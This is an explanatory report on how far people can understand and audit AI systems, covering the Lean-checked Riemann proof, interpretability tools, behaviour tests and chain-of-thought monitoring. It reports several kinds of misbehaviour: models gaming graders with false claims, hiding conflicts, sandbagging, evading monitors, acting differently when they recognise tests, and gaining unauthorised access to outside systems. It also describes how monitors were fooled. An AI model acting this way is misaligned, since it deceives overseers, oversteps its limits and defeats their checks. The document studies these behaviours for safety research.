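Creel argued that scientists need to give explanations and to spot artefacts, which are results produced by the program and not by the thing it models. She was answering philosophers who would treat opaque systems as instruments and ask only whether the results are good. Where full transparency is impossible, she recommends seeking the kind of transparency most useful for the task. Her scheme has a gap for trained networks because it depends on there being a knowable algorithm, and a network may follow no procedure short enough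 for a person to state. The scheme also wasn't designed to cover how training produces abilities or what an output means.

In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls what people take on when they get answers first and explanations later "intellectual debt". Medicine has long had such debt, because some drugs work for unknown reasons. Relying on one unexplained system can be sensible, but Zittrain was concerned about what happens as these systems accumulate. Without a theory, the only way to find a harmful interaction between them is to test for it. Ten systems form 45 pairs and 100 systems form 4,950, not counting larger combinations.

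His best-known example is of two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs each set a price based on the other's, until a used biology book cost more than a million dollars. The example supports his warning about interactions better than the idea of debt. Both programs apparently followed simple rules that their owners could have explained, so understanding each program separately would not have prevented the problem.

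The debt metaphor has other limits. Nobody has a unit for intellectual debt, so nobody can say whether it is growing faster than researchers reduce it. Some of it never causes problems, because the unexplained answer keeps working. Companies also replace AI models so often that researchers may finish explaining one after everybody has stopped using it. The explanation is then of little use unless it also applies to the next model.

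### A proof that computers checked before people understood it

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that, if this is true, the primes never stray far from their expected pattern.

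On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Only one of the more than 175,000 files reportedly contained any comments (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). Alpöge wrote no ordinary paper, only a short note describing the idea. An expert told Quanta Magazine that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Specialists who had only the note might have rejected a correct proof.

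*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that every file compiled without errors. Two independently written kernels, the programs that check whether each step follows from the rules, also accepted the whole proof.

The certificate, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), appeared the next day. It used four criteria from a blog post published the previous week, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): the Lean statement has to match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code has to compile, the theorem it proves has to be that same statement, and the proof has to be valid.

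Computers can handle most of this, but only people can settle whether the statement means what it should. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted a statement in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. The Hodge conjecture is much harder to state, and at the time of the post, a Lean version needed more than 10,000 lines on top of that library. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 290 of them with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

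The proof checkers also need checking. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in them during 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being asked, but he built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It was ready just in time for Alpöge's release.

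By 21 November people knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, about as surely as they know anything in mathematics. They understood the statement, the rules of logic and the checking programs, which are all small compared with the proof. In Creel's terms, anyone could inspect all the code and repeat the run, but nobody could explain how the argument worked.

#### From 17 million lines to 76,000

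Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything the final theorem didn't use. According to Jay, this removed at most 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the proof, while the rest built the tools for it, including many mature theories that Mathlib lacked.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. One edition had about 76,000 lines, and a longer one, made for people to read, had about 300,000 lines of code plus explanatory notes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the short edition and found that it proved exactly the same statements.

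At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need about 24 years to read the original proof and a little over five weeks to read the short edition. The original was essentially opaque, in Humphreys's sense, to any one reader. Since the short edition was not, the opacity came from how Claude and Alpöge had written the argument rather than from the theorem.

Jay's estimate that the short edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 ordinary pages is probably too high. It assumes the original was 250,000 pages long, a figure Alpöge later called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. With that length, the same arithmetic yields about 310 pages, though compressed code probably needs more explanation per line.

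In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador suggests that what feels like understanding is compression, a theory small enough to run in your head. The two editions show that this is only partly right. The edition for human readers has about four times as much code as the other, even without its explanatory notes, so the shortest version of an argument isn't always the easiest to follow. Someone could memorise all 76,000 lines and still be unable to answer a simple question about them.

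#### What mathematicians can explain so far

The outline of the proof is now fairly clear. Naskręcki's *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a bound across long ranges of numbers. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would be incompatible with such a bound. The third rules out zeros on the left as well, because the function's mirror symmetry about the line means that a zero on the left would imply one on the right.

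The second and third steps use familiar methods, and mathematicians have checked them separately by computer, assuming the ceiling. Proving the ceiling is the hard part, because it takes long chains of "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another, along with several other advanced theories.

Rubinstein used AI tools from three companies to help write a draft guide in the style of classical number theory. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader still depends on the Lean code at those thirteen points. Counting those points is a good way to measure how far the explanation had got, and a better one than asking mathematicians whether they feel they understand the proof.

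The breadth of the argument makes it harder for any one person to follow. Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics and found that the Riemann proof spanned the equivalent of 12, the most of the five. He warns that he is not a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic. On 24 November, Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was still too long, broad and rough to tell whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere. A week later, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

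#### What certainty is worth without an explanation

Mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". Yates points out that the proof of the hypothesis establishes the conclusions of all these theorems, and would do so even if nobody ever understood the proof.

But mathematicians had for decades expected the hypothesis to be true, and they wanted a proof to explain why. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), written two months before Alpöge's release, describes proofs as a proxy for the real goal, human understanding. The proxy worked as long as nobody could produce a proof without understanding it. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have received it for solving open problems.

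De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has special status because people can grasp and share it. A reader who follows a proof has their own reasons for believing the theorem and needn't take anyone's word for it. They identify a real loss, but "empty" is too strong. They acknowledge that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians constantly rely on colleagues in other specialities. Repeating the Lean check takes less trust than believing a referee, and anyone with a decent computer can do it.

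The difference between certainty and understanding matters in practice when someone asks a new question. Alpöge, for example, expects the method to extend to a still wider family of functions. A certificate for the existing theorem doesn't help anyone judge whether he is right, but a mathematician who understood the central estimate could probably say where the method would fail.

Even a mathematician who understood every line of the proof would understand only Claude's output. Claude suggested an enormous length for one chain of theta lifts, which astonished Alpöge. The proof shows that the suggestion works, but not why Claude thought of it, what in Claude's training made that possible, or what Claude will do with the next problem.

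People can't simply copy Lean's success to certify an AI system they don't understand. Lean works because mathematicians can state a theorem exactly and because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Nobody has stated "this model will not deceive its users" exactly, let alone written a program that could check it.

### Enough understanding for a decision

Fully understanding an AI system would mean passing all five tests for everything the system does. Nobody understands any large model this well, and few decisions require it. A person understands enough for a particular decision when learning more would be unlikely to change it. For example, a mathematician who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis in another proof understands enough once the proof of the hypothesis has been checked, but one who wants to extend the method behind that proof still has most of it left to understand.

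The kind of understanding to look for also depends on the decision it will inform. An investigator explaining an accident needs to know why the system took one action. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know the mechanism behind it, or how training produced it. A company about to release a model mainly needs to predict its behaviour.

How much understanding is enough depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose an AI agent saves a firm $1 per invoice, and a serious error costs $1,000. The agent is worth using if it makes such errors less than once in 1,000 invoices. By a standard statistical rule, n trials without an error give 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n. The firm could therefore rely on 3,000 trials without a serious error, without knowing how the agent works, provided that real invoices resemble the test ones.

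If a serious error costs $1 million instead, the firm needs three million clean trials. If the error can't be undone, for example because the agent could switch off the systems that monitor it, the firm may not realistically be able to run enough trials. It would then have to understand the mechanism well enough to rule the error out, or limit what the agent can do.

The promise that people will understand AI before it transforms the world is incomplete until someone specifies which decision that understanding is meant to inform. For example, a government deciding whether to let a company hand its AI research over to AI needs to be able to predict, before the handover, how those systems will behave with little supervision.

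## How far researchers can see inside current models

Interpretability researchers mostly study the mechanism inside a model, hoping to explain what it did and predict what it will do. For every token (a word or part of a word) that a language model reads or writes, each layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A company can easily record as many activations as it likes, but working out what they mean is difficult.

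### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers came to think that single neurons are a poor guide to what a network represents because of superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. On this view, the network stores each concept as a direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons.

In a network with just two neurons, for example, any activation is an arrow on a flat page, and the network can store three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, a later layer measures how far the activation points along that concept's arrow. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the measurement is 1 for that concept and −0.5 for each of the others, and the network can ignore negative values. If two concepts are present at that strength, each measures 0.5. If all three are equally present, the arrows cancel out and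 the information is lost. Superposition therefore works when few concepts occur together, and any one passage of text involves very few of the concepts a model can represent.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the packing. Researchers train it on a large collection of activations and give it far more internal units, which they call features, than an activation has numbers. For each activation h, the SAE assigns every feature a strength f of zero or more. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned arrow per feature, each scaled by its strength. Training minimises:

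loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between h and the rebuilt activation ĥ. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss for every feature in use, at a rate set by λ. There are so many features that endless combinations would rebuild h perfectly, and most would mean nothing, so the penalty favours combinations of only a few. If the model does store concepts as separate arrows, those few features should be close to the arrows it uses. A larger λ makes the result easier to read but the reconstruction worse. A person or another AI then names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

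The best-known results come from older models. In 2024 Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would make 30 million at most 3% of the total.

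An SAE's reconstruction of a model's activations also leaves out information the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with this reconstruction usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, but that converting the damage into computing power is hard to do well.

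Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and came away disappointed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but was mostly wrong. Attempts to use SAEs to remove particular knowledge from a model went about as badly. SAEs did reveal things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model can recall any facts about a given person or thing. The team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovery, but that researchers who already know what to look for do better to build a dataset for it. Anthropic still uses SAEs, and the June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates* introduced a new variant.

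### Were the neurons readable all along?

Nick Cammarata helped find the circuit in an image model that first suggested superposition. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and thinks he and his colleagues misread the circuit. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

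He argues that what looks like a jumble is usually one idea that has branched out. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call these patterns unrelated. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites further evidence from Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly on a small share of its neurons at any moment.

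If Cammarata is right, researchers can study the network directly and avoid the SAE's reconstruction error. But he calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. Researchers can also give a neuron a sensible label without knowing what the rest of the network does with its output. And testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the result holds for their unpublished architectures. OpenAI may soon find out whether it holds for its own. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

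### Tracing a circuit

A list of the concepts present in a model doesn't explain how it gets from a question to an answer. Circuit tracing tries to fill this gap for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active.
2. Estimate how much each feature strengthens or weakens later features and the final answer. The result is an attribution graph.
3. Remove the weak links, so that a person can read what is left.
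4. Alter a feature in the model and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Amodei gives the example of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature through a circuit for "located within", and "Texas" and "capital" together then activate "Austin". The graph of these activations is evidence that the model took the intermediate step rather than recalling a memorised answer. Anthropic's researchers found better evidence in 2025, when they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones and the model answered "Sacramento".

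The researchers could predict what an alteration would do, which shows that they understood the mechanism. But that understanding covers very little of the model. By April 2025 Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

Researchers can also look for intermediate steps like "Texas" with the Jacobian lens, which doesn't require building a whole graph. It calculates how small changes in a middle layer would affect the model's output, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to translate the layer's activations into words. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version that discards the noisiest data and finds intermediate steps more reliably.

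### Turning activations into sentences

SAEs and circuits both leave a lot of interpreting to the researcher. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had a language model do it instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both adapted from the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of:

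‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the pair by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect.

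Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained both halves on passages of text paired with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read each passage. This brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

The loss doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even readable, so the two halves could have developed a private code. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. The researchers also checked the explanations in five settings where they knew what information the activation ought to contain. Accuracy improved during training in all five, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification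 test, for example, the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86%.

Two experiments tested whether the explanations describe something that affects the model's behaviour. In the first, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt activations from the old and new explanations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd.

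The second experiment is more convincing. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers much more often. This edit didn't mention odd numbers, whereas their edit to the rabbit text contained the word "mouse" and might simply have made that word more likely. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original effect through Anthropic's public interface.

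#### What NLAs added to the audit of Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it examined Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the NLA explanations repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model wrote any Russian. The model still answered in Russian after researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The researchers suspected that some training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such data when they searched for it.

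In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91", active since the question, outweighed one for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's result.

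In both cases people had already noticed something strange, and the NLA helped to explain it. A case from the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to detection. The model had instructions not to use macros in a program, but it used one anyway and added a line declaring that it hadn't. The NLA text described the line as a trick to mislead a grader, though nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader.

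#### How a readable explanation can be false

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and that true statements were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training.

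The training objective probably explains part of this. If the verbaliser names the wrong king from the right dynasty, the reconstructor still gets roughly the right direction, so the error is penalised only lightly. Consistent with this, deleting false but relevant statements hurt reconstruction more than deleting irrelevant ones. The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so it can add details that usually accompany what it detects and report them as though the activation contained them. It also learned its style from another model's speculative summaries of what a model might think.

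Readers can check the verbaliser's statements about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for its statements about what the model was thinking, which are the ones an auditor cares about. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to NLAs for this reason, arguing that the verbaliser can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. The objection is fair if researchers treat the verbaliser's output as a transcript of the model's thoughts. It is weaker when they use the output to form a hypothesis and then test it another way, as they did with the training data and the attribution graph.

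### Finding a flaw that somebody planted

Researchers don't know in advance what flaws a real model has, so they also test their auditing methods on models with planted flaws. Amodei describes an exercise in which a "red team" deliberately introduced a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. He doesn't report how many teams failed or whether those with the tools did better, so his account is weak evidence that the tools improve audits.

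Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent as the auditor, which let them compare tools. The flawed model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted a reward model (an AI that grades answers during training) would score highly. It was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, including higher scores for chocolate in recipes and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

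The auditor, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use whichever tools the researchers allowed in that run. To succeed, it had to find the root cause and not just spot the chocolate. The root cause was that the model knew its odd behaviour exploited documented biases.

| What the auditor could use | Result |
|---|---|
| NLAs, without any training data | Could find the root cause |
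| SAEs, with or without training data | No reliable improvement |
| All the training data, plus NLAs | Better than all the training data without them |
| Only the early training data, which included the invented documents | Did well by searching, and NLAs added nothing |

In a typical success with an NLA, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read explanations describing this as a known reward-model bias. The SAEs had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

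Auditors with all the training data assumed that the fault lay in the later stages of training and searched mostly there. They did worse than auditors with only the early data, who searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. An ordinary search was therefore as good as any interpretability tool when the auditor had the right documents, but outsiders who audit a company's model usually have no training data.

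The result has some limits. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The researchers picked a better layer because earlier work had located the relevant feature there, guidance they wouldn't have had with an unknown flaw. They also changed the grading rules to count evidence from a model's internals, which the old rules undervalued. The change was reasonable, but it helped the auditors with NLAs.

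### Why finding nothing proves little

Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that people who hope interpretability will settle whether a model is deceptive see the flaws of behavioural tests clearly but overlook equally serious ones in interpretability. They reason, as Nanda once did, that a model that can fake its behaviour would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Finding a deceptive mechanism would tell researchers something important, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda asks how much of a model they would need to understand to rule that out: "90%? 99%? 99.99%?"

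A positive audit result can be stronger evidence than a negative one. In an invented example, one model in five has a hidden goal, and an audit detects half of those models and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. A positive result raises the chance of a hidden goal from 20% to 86%, while a negative result lowers it only to 11%. If the audit detected 95% of the models with hidden goals, a negative result would lower the chance to about 1%. Auditors therefore need to know the detection rate to interpret a negative result, but they can measure it only on flaws that people planted or have already found some other way.

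NLAs have already produced a misleading negative result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested in NLA explanations of 50 random tokens from each transcript. They found signs in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. But on another evaluation, where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, the explanations showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. Even explanations of tokens right next to the written remark showed no sign of awareness, so an auditor relying only on the NLA would have missed it.

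In the comments on Nanda's post, one reader suggested that if people understand 99.9% of a model, they can avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that explanations so far had covered perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they dealt with. The proposal is sound in principle, but it requires a nearly complete understanding of the model, which researchers lack.

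Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests can give high reliability against superintelligent systems either. He wants to combine imperfect methods that fail in different ways. If two methods each miss 30% of flawed models and their misses are independent, together they miss 9%. He acknowledges that huge numbers of AI researchers might find something better.

### Two teams change their aim

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would instead work on practical safety problems, judging its methods by measurable results. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that progress on the ambitious approach, including their own, had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still made sizeable errors, with no sign that these would go away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate,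 which hides what the first part did. The most important behaviour now happens over long sequences of actions and tool calls, where most existing techniques struggle.

They also wanted results soon, because they thought AGI might be two to five years away. Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it had become so good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers used the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Anthropic's researchers understood very little of what was going on inside the model, and SAEs had not given them a better direction than the two prompts did.

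Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Lindsey writes that it now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and to basic science on how models think and generalise. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

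Some people still defend the older aim. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin restricting themselves to plans that would prove useful within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that once teams judge interpretability by its performance on tasks, they will keep whatever outperforms a low-effort behavioural method, whether or not it improves understanding of the model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reply that a task can test understanding, for example by requiring researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving.

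Nanda's point about negative results is a good argument for the aim that his team gave up. Practical methods can catch more flaws, but only something close to complete understanding could show that a model has none. This doesn't show that such understanding is achievable. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept pursuing it as "one bet among several", and if Cammarata's hypothesis survives testing by other groups, that pursuit will be much more likely to succeed.

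### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". In the same essay he bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. Because the company's goal was so similar to his prediction but had an earlier date, it was presumably ambitious even then.

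"Reliably" and "most" are not defined with numbers. The NLA experiment covers one flaw in one model. A fair test would plant many different flaws in many models, give auditors the models without the training data, and count both the flaws they find and the false alarms.

The worst problems that Anthropic has reported came to light through transcripts instead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search mistakenly left out some transcripts, and the fourth case turned up among those in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case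 as serious.

NLAs could not have done that job because they write about 500 tokens for each activation. Reading 50 activations from each of 481 million transcripts would produce about 12 trillion tokens of explanation. Simple probes, which check activations for one pattern, use little enough compute to run much more widely, but someone has to choose the pattern beforehand.

Interpretability now helps explain problems that people have already noticed, and it occasionally reveals one they haven't. Anthropic will probably miss its goal on any strict reading, even if "by 2027" means the end of that year. The change of aim may help somewhat, because the team is now working directly on catching misbehaviour that models don't put into words. A published detection rate of 80% or more, with few false alarms and on varied flaws that the auditors knew nothing about, would be a good reason to think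 the goal was within reach.

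## How far behaviour tests and written reasoning can be trusted

People can judge a model without looking inside it, by testing what it does or by reading what it writes while it works. In a behaviour test, researchers put the model in a situation, such as a coding job where cheating would be easy, and count how often it misbehaves. Anyone who relies on the count assumes that the test resembles the situations the model will face in use, and that the model doesn't behave better because it is being tested.

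A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it answers or acts. Reading this text can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. It can also mislead, because the text may omit the reasoning that determined the action, or give an acceptable-sounding reason for something the model was going to do anyway.

There is a decent argument that a model's difficult plans should show up in its written reasoning. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if a problem needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. But it may not need to write anything down for an easy plan.

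METR (2026) showed how much Anthropic's monitoring depends on models reasoning in writing. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat, but this is true only as long as models have to plot in writing.

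### GPT-6 Astra is harder to read

Monitorability is how far people can catch a model's problems by reading its outputs and written reasoning. To measure it, researchers need runs in which they already know whether the model did something wrong, for instance because they gave it a secret sabotage task in half of them. A monitor, usually another AI, reads each run and gives a verdict. A simple score is:

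score = share of bad runs caught × share of good runs cleared

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no good runs. One that catches 80% of the bad runs and clears 95% of the good ones scores 0.76. The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so comparing two models fairly requires the same monitor for both.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, reports that monitorability has fallen since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. The overview gives no scores, but the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". Since the drop appears at most lengths, Astra probably isn't harder to monitor just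 because it writes less.

OpenAI also measured controllability, meaning how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. A test might ask it to solve a problem without mentioning a particular fact in its reasoning. Forkast gives scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The rise, which Forkast describes as an improvement, makes things worse for anyone who relies on reading the reasoning, because a model that can leave things out on request also has the skill to leave them out without being asked.

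When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it deliberately underperformed in evaluations without getting caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, so they don't establish how it tends to behave. OpenAI found no sign of steganography (hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text), so it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which is what we would expect from the argument about fixed computation.

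The argument may not hold for much longer. According to Forkast, Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which makes its internal traces much less legible. Recurrent designs generally send information through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI says the technique has little or nothing to do with the drop in monitorability. If the technique is the cause, a developer could avoid the problem by choosing another design. Otherwise, the cause is something else about how OpenAI builds more capable models, and other companies may well run into it too.

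Anthropic's interpretability team has also seen models solve more problems without written reasoning. Companies can also make written reasoning less trustworthy by accident, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good learns to produce it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has disclosed exposing its models' chains of thought to this kind of pressure, in his words "quite a lot".

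When models become harder to monitor, a fall in detected misbehaviour also becomes harder to interpret. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. That could happen because Astra misbehaved half as often or because the monitor caught half as large a share of its misbehaviour. Monitors that can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning probably haven't worsened enough to explain the whole drop, so some of the improvement is likely to be real. Readers could estimate how much only if OpenAI published the monitor's detection rate for each model.

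### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. This recognition can change how the model behaves, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Models often recognise a test without writing that they have. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April 2026, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing anything about it. Only tools that examine the model's internals revealed this. Anthropic again describes the rates of evaluation awareness in its successor, Mythos 5, as significant and "not always verbalized". Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, puts hidden awareness of being graded at about 24% of training episodes in coding environments that were especially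 easy to game, and about 3% in real use. The model can evidently tell a test from a real job some of the time, but the gap doesn't measure how well, because those coding environments weren't typical.

If a model recognises 29% of its tests as tests, the evidence from them is only slightly weaker. Suppose it passes 3,000 tests without a serious error, which would normally put its error rate below about 0.1%. If it might have behaved well in 29% of them only because it recognised them, the other 2,130 still count, and the limit rises to 0.14%. If it recognised 95%, only 150 would count, and the limit would be 2%.

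The calculation assumes the model is equally likely to recognise any test. But an unusually good chance to sabotage something probably looks more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does, so the most important tests may lose most of their value.

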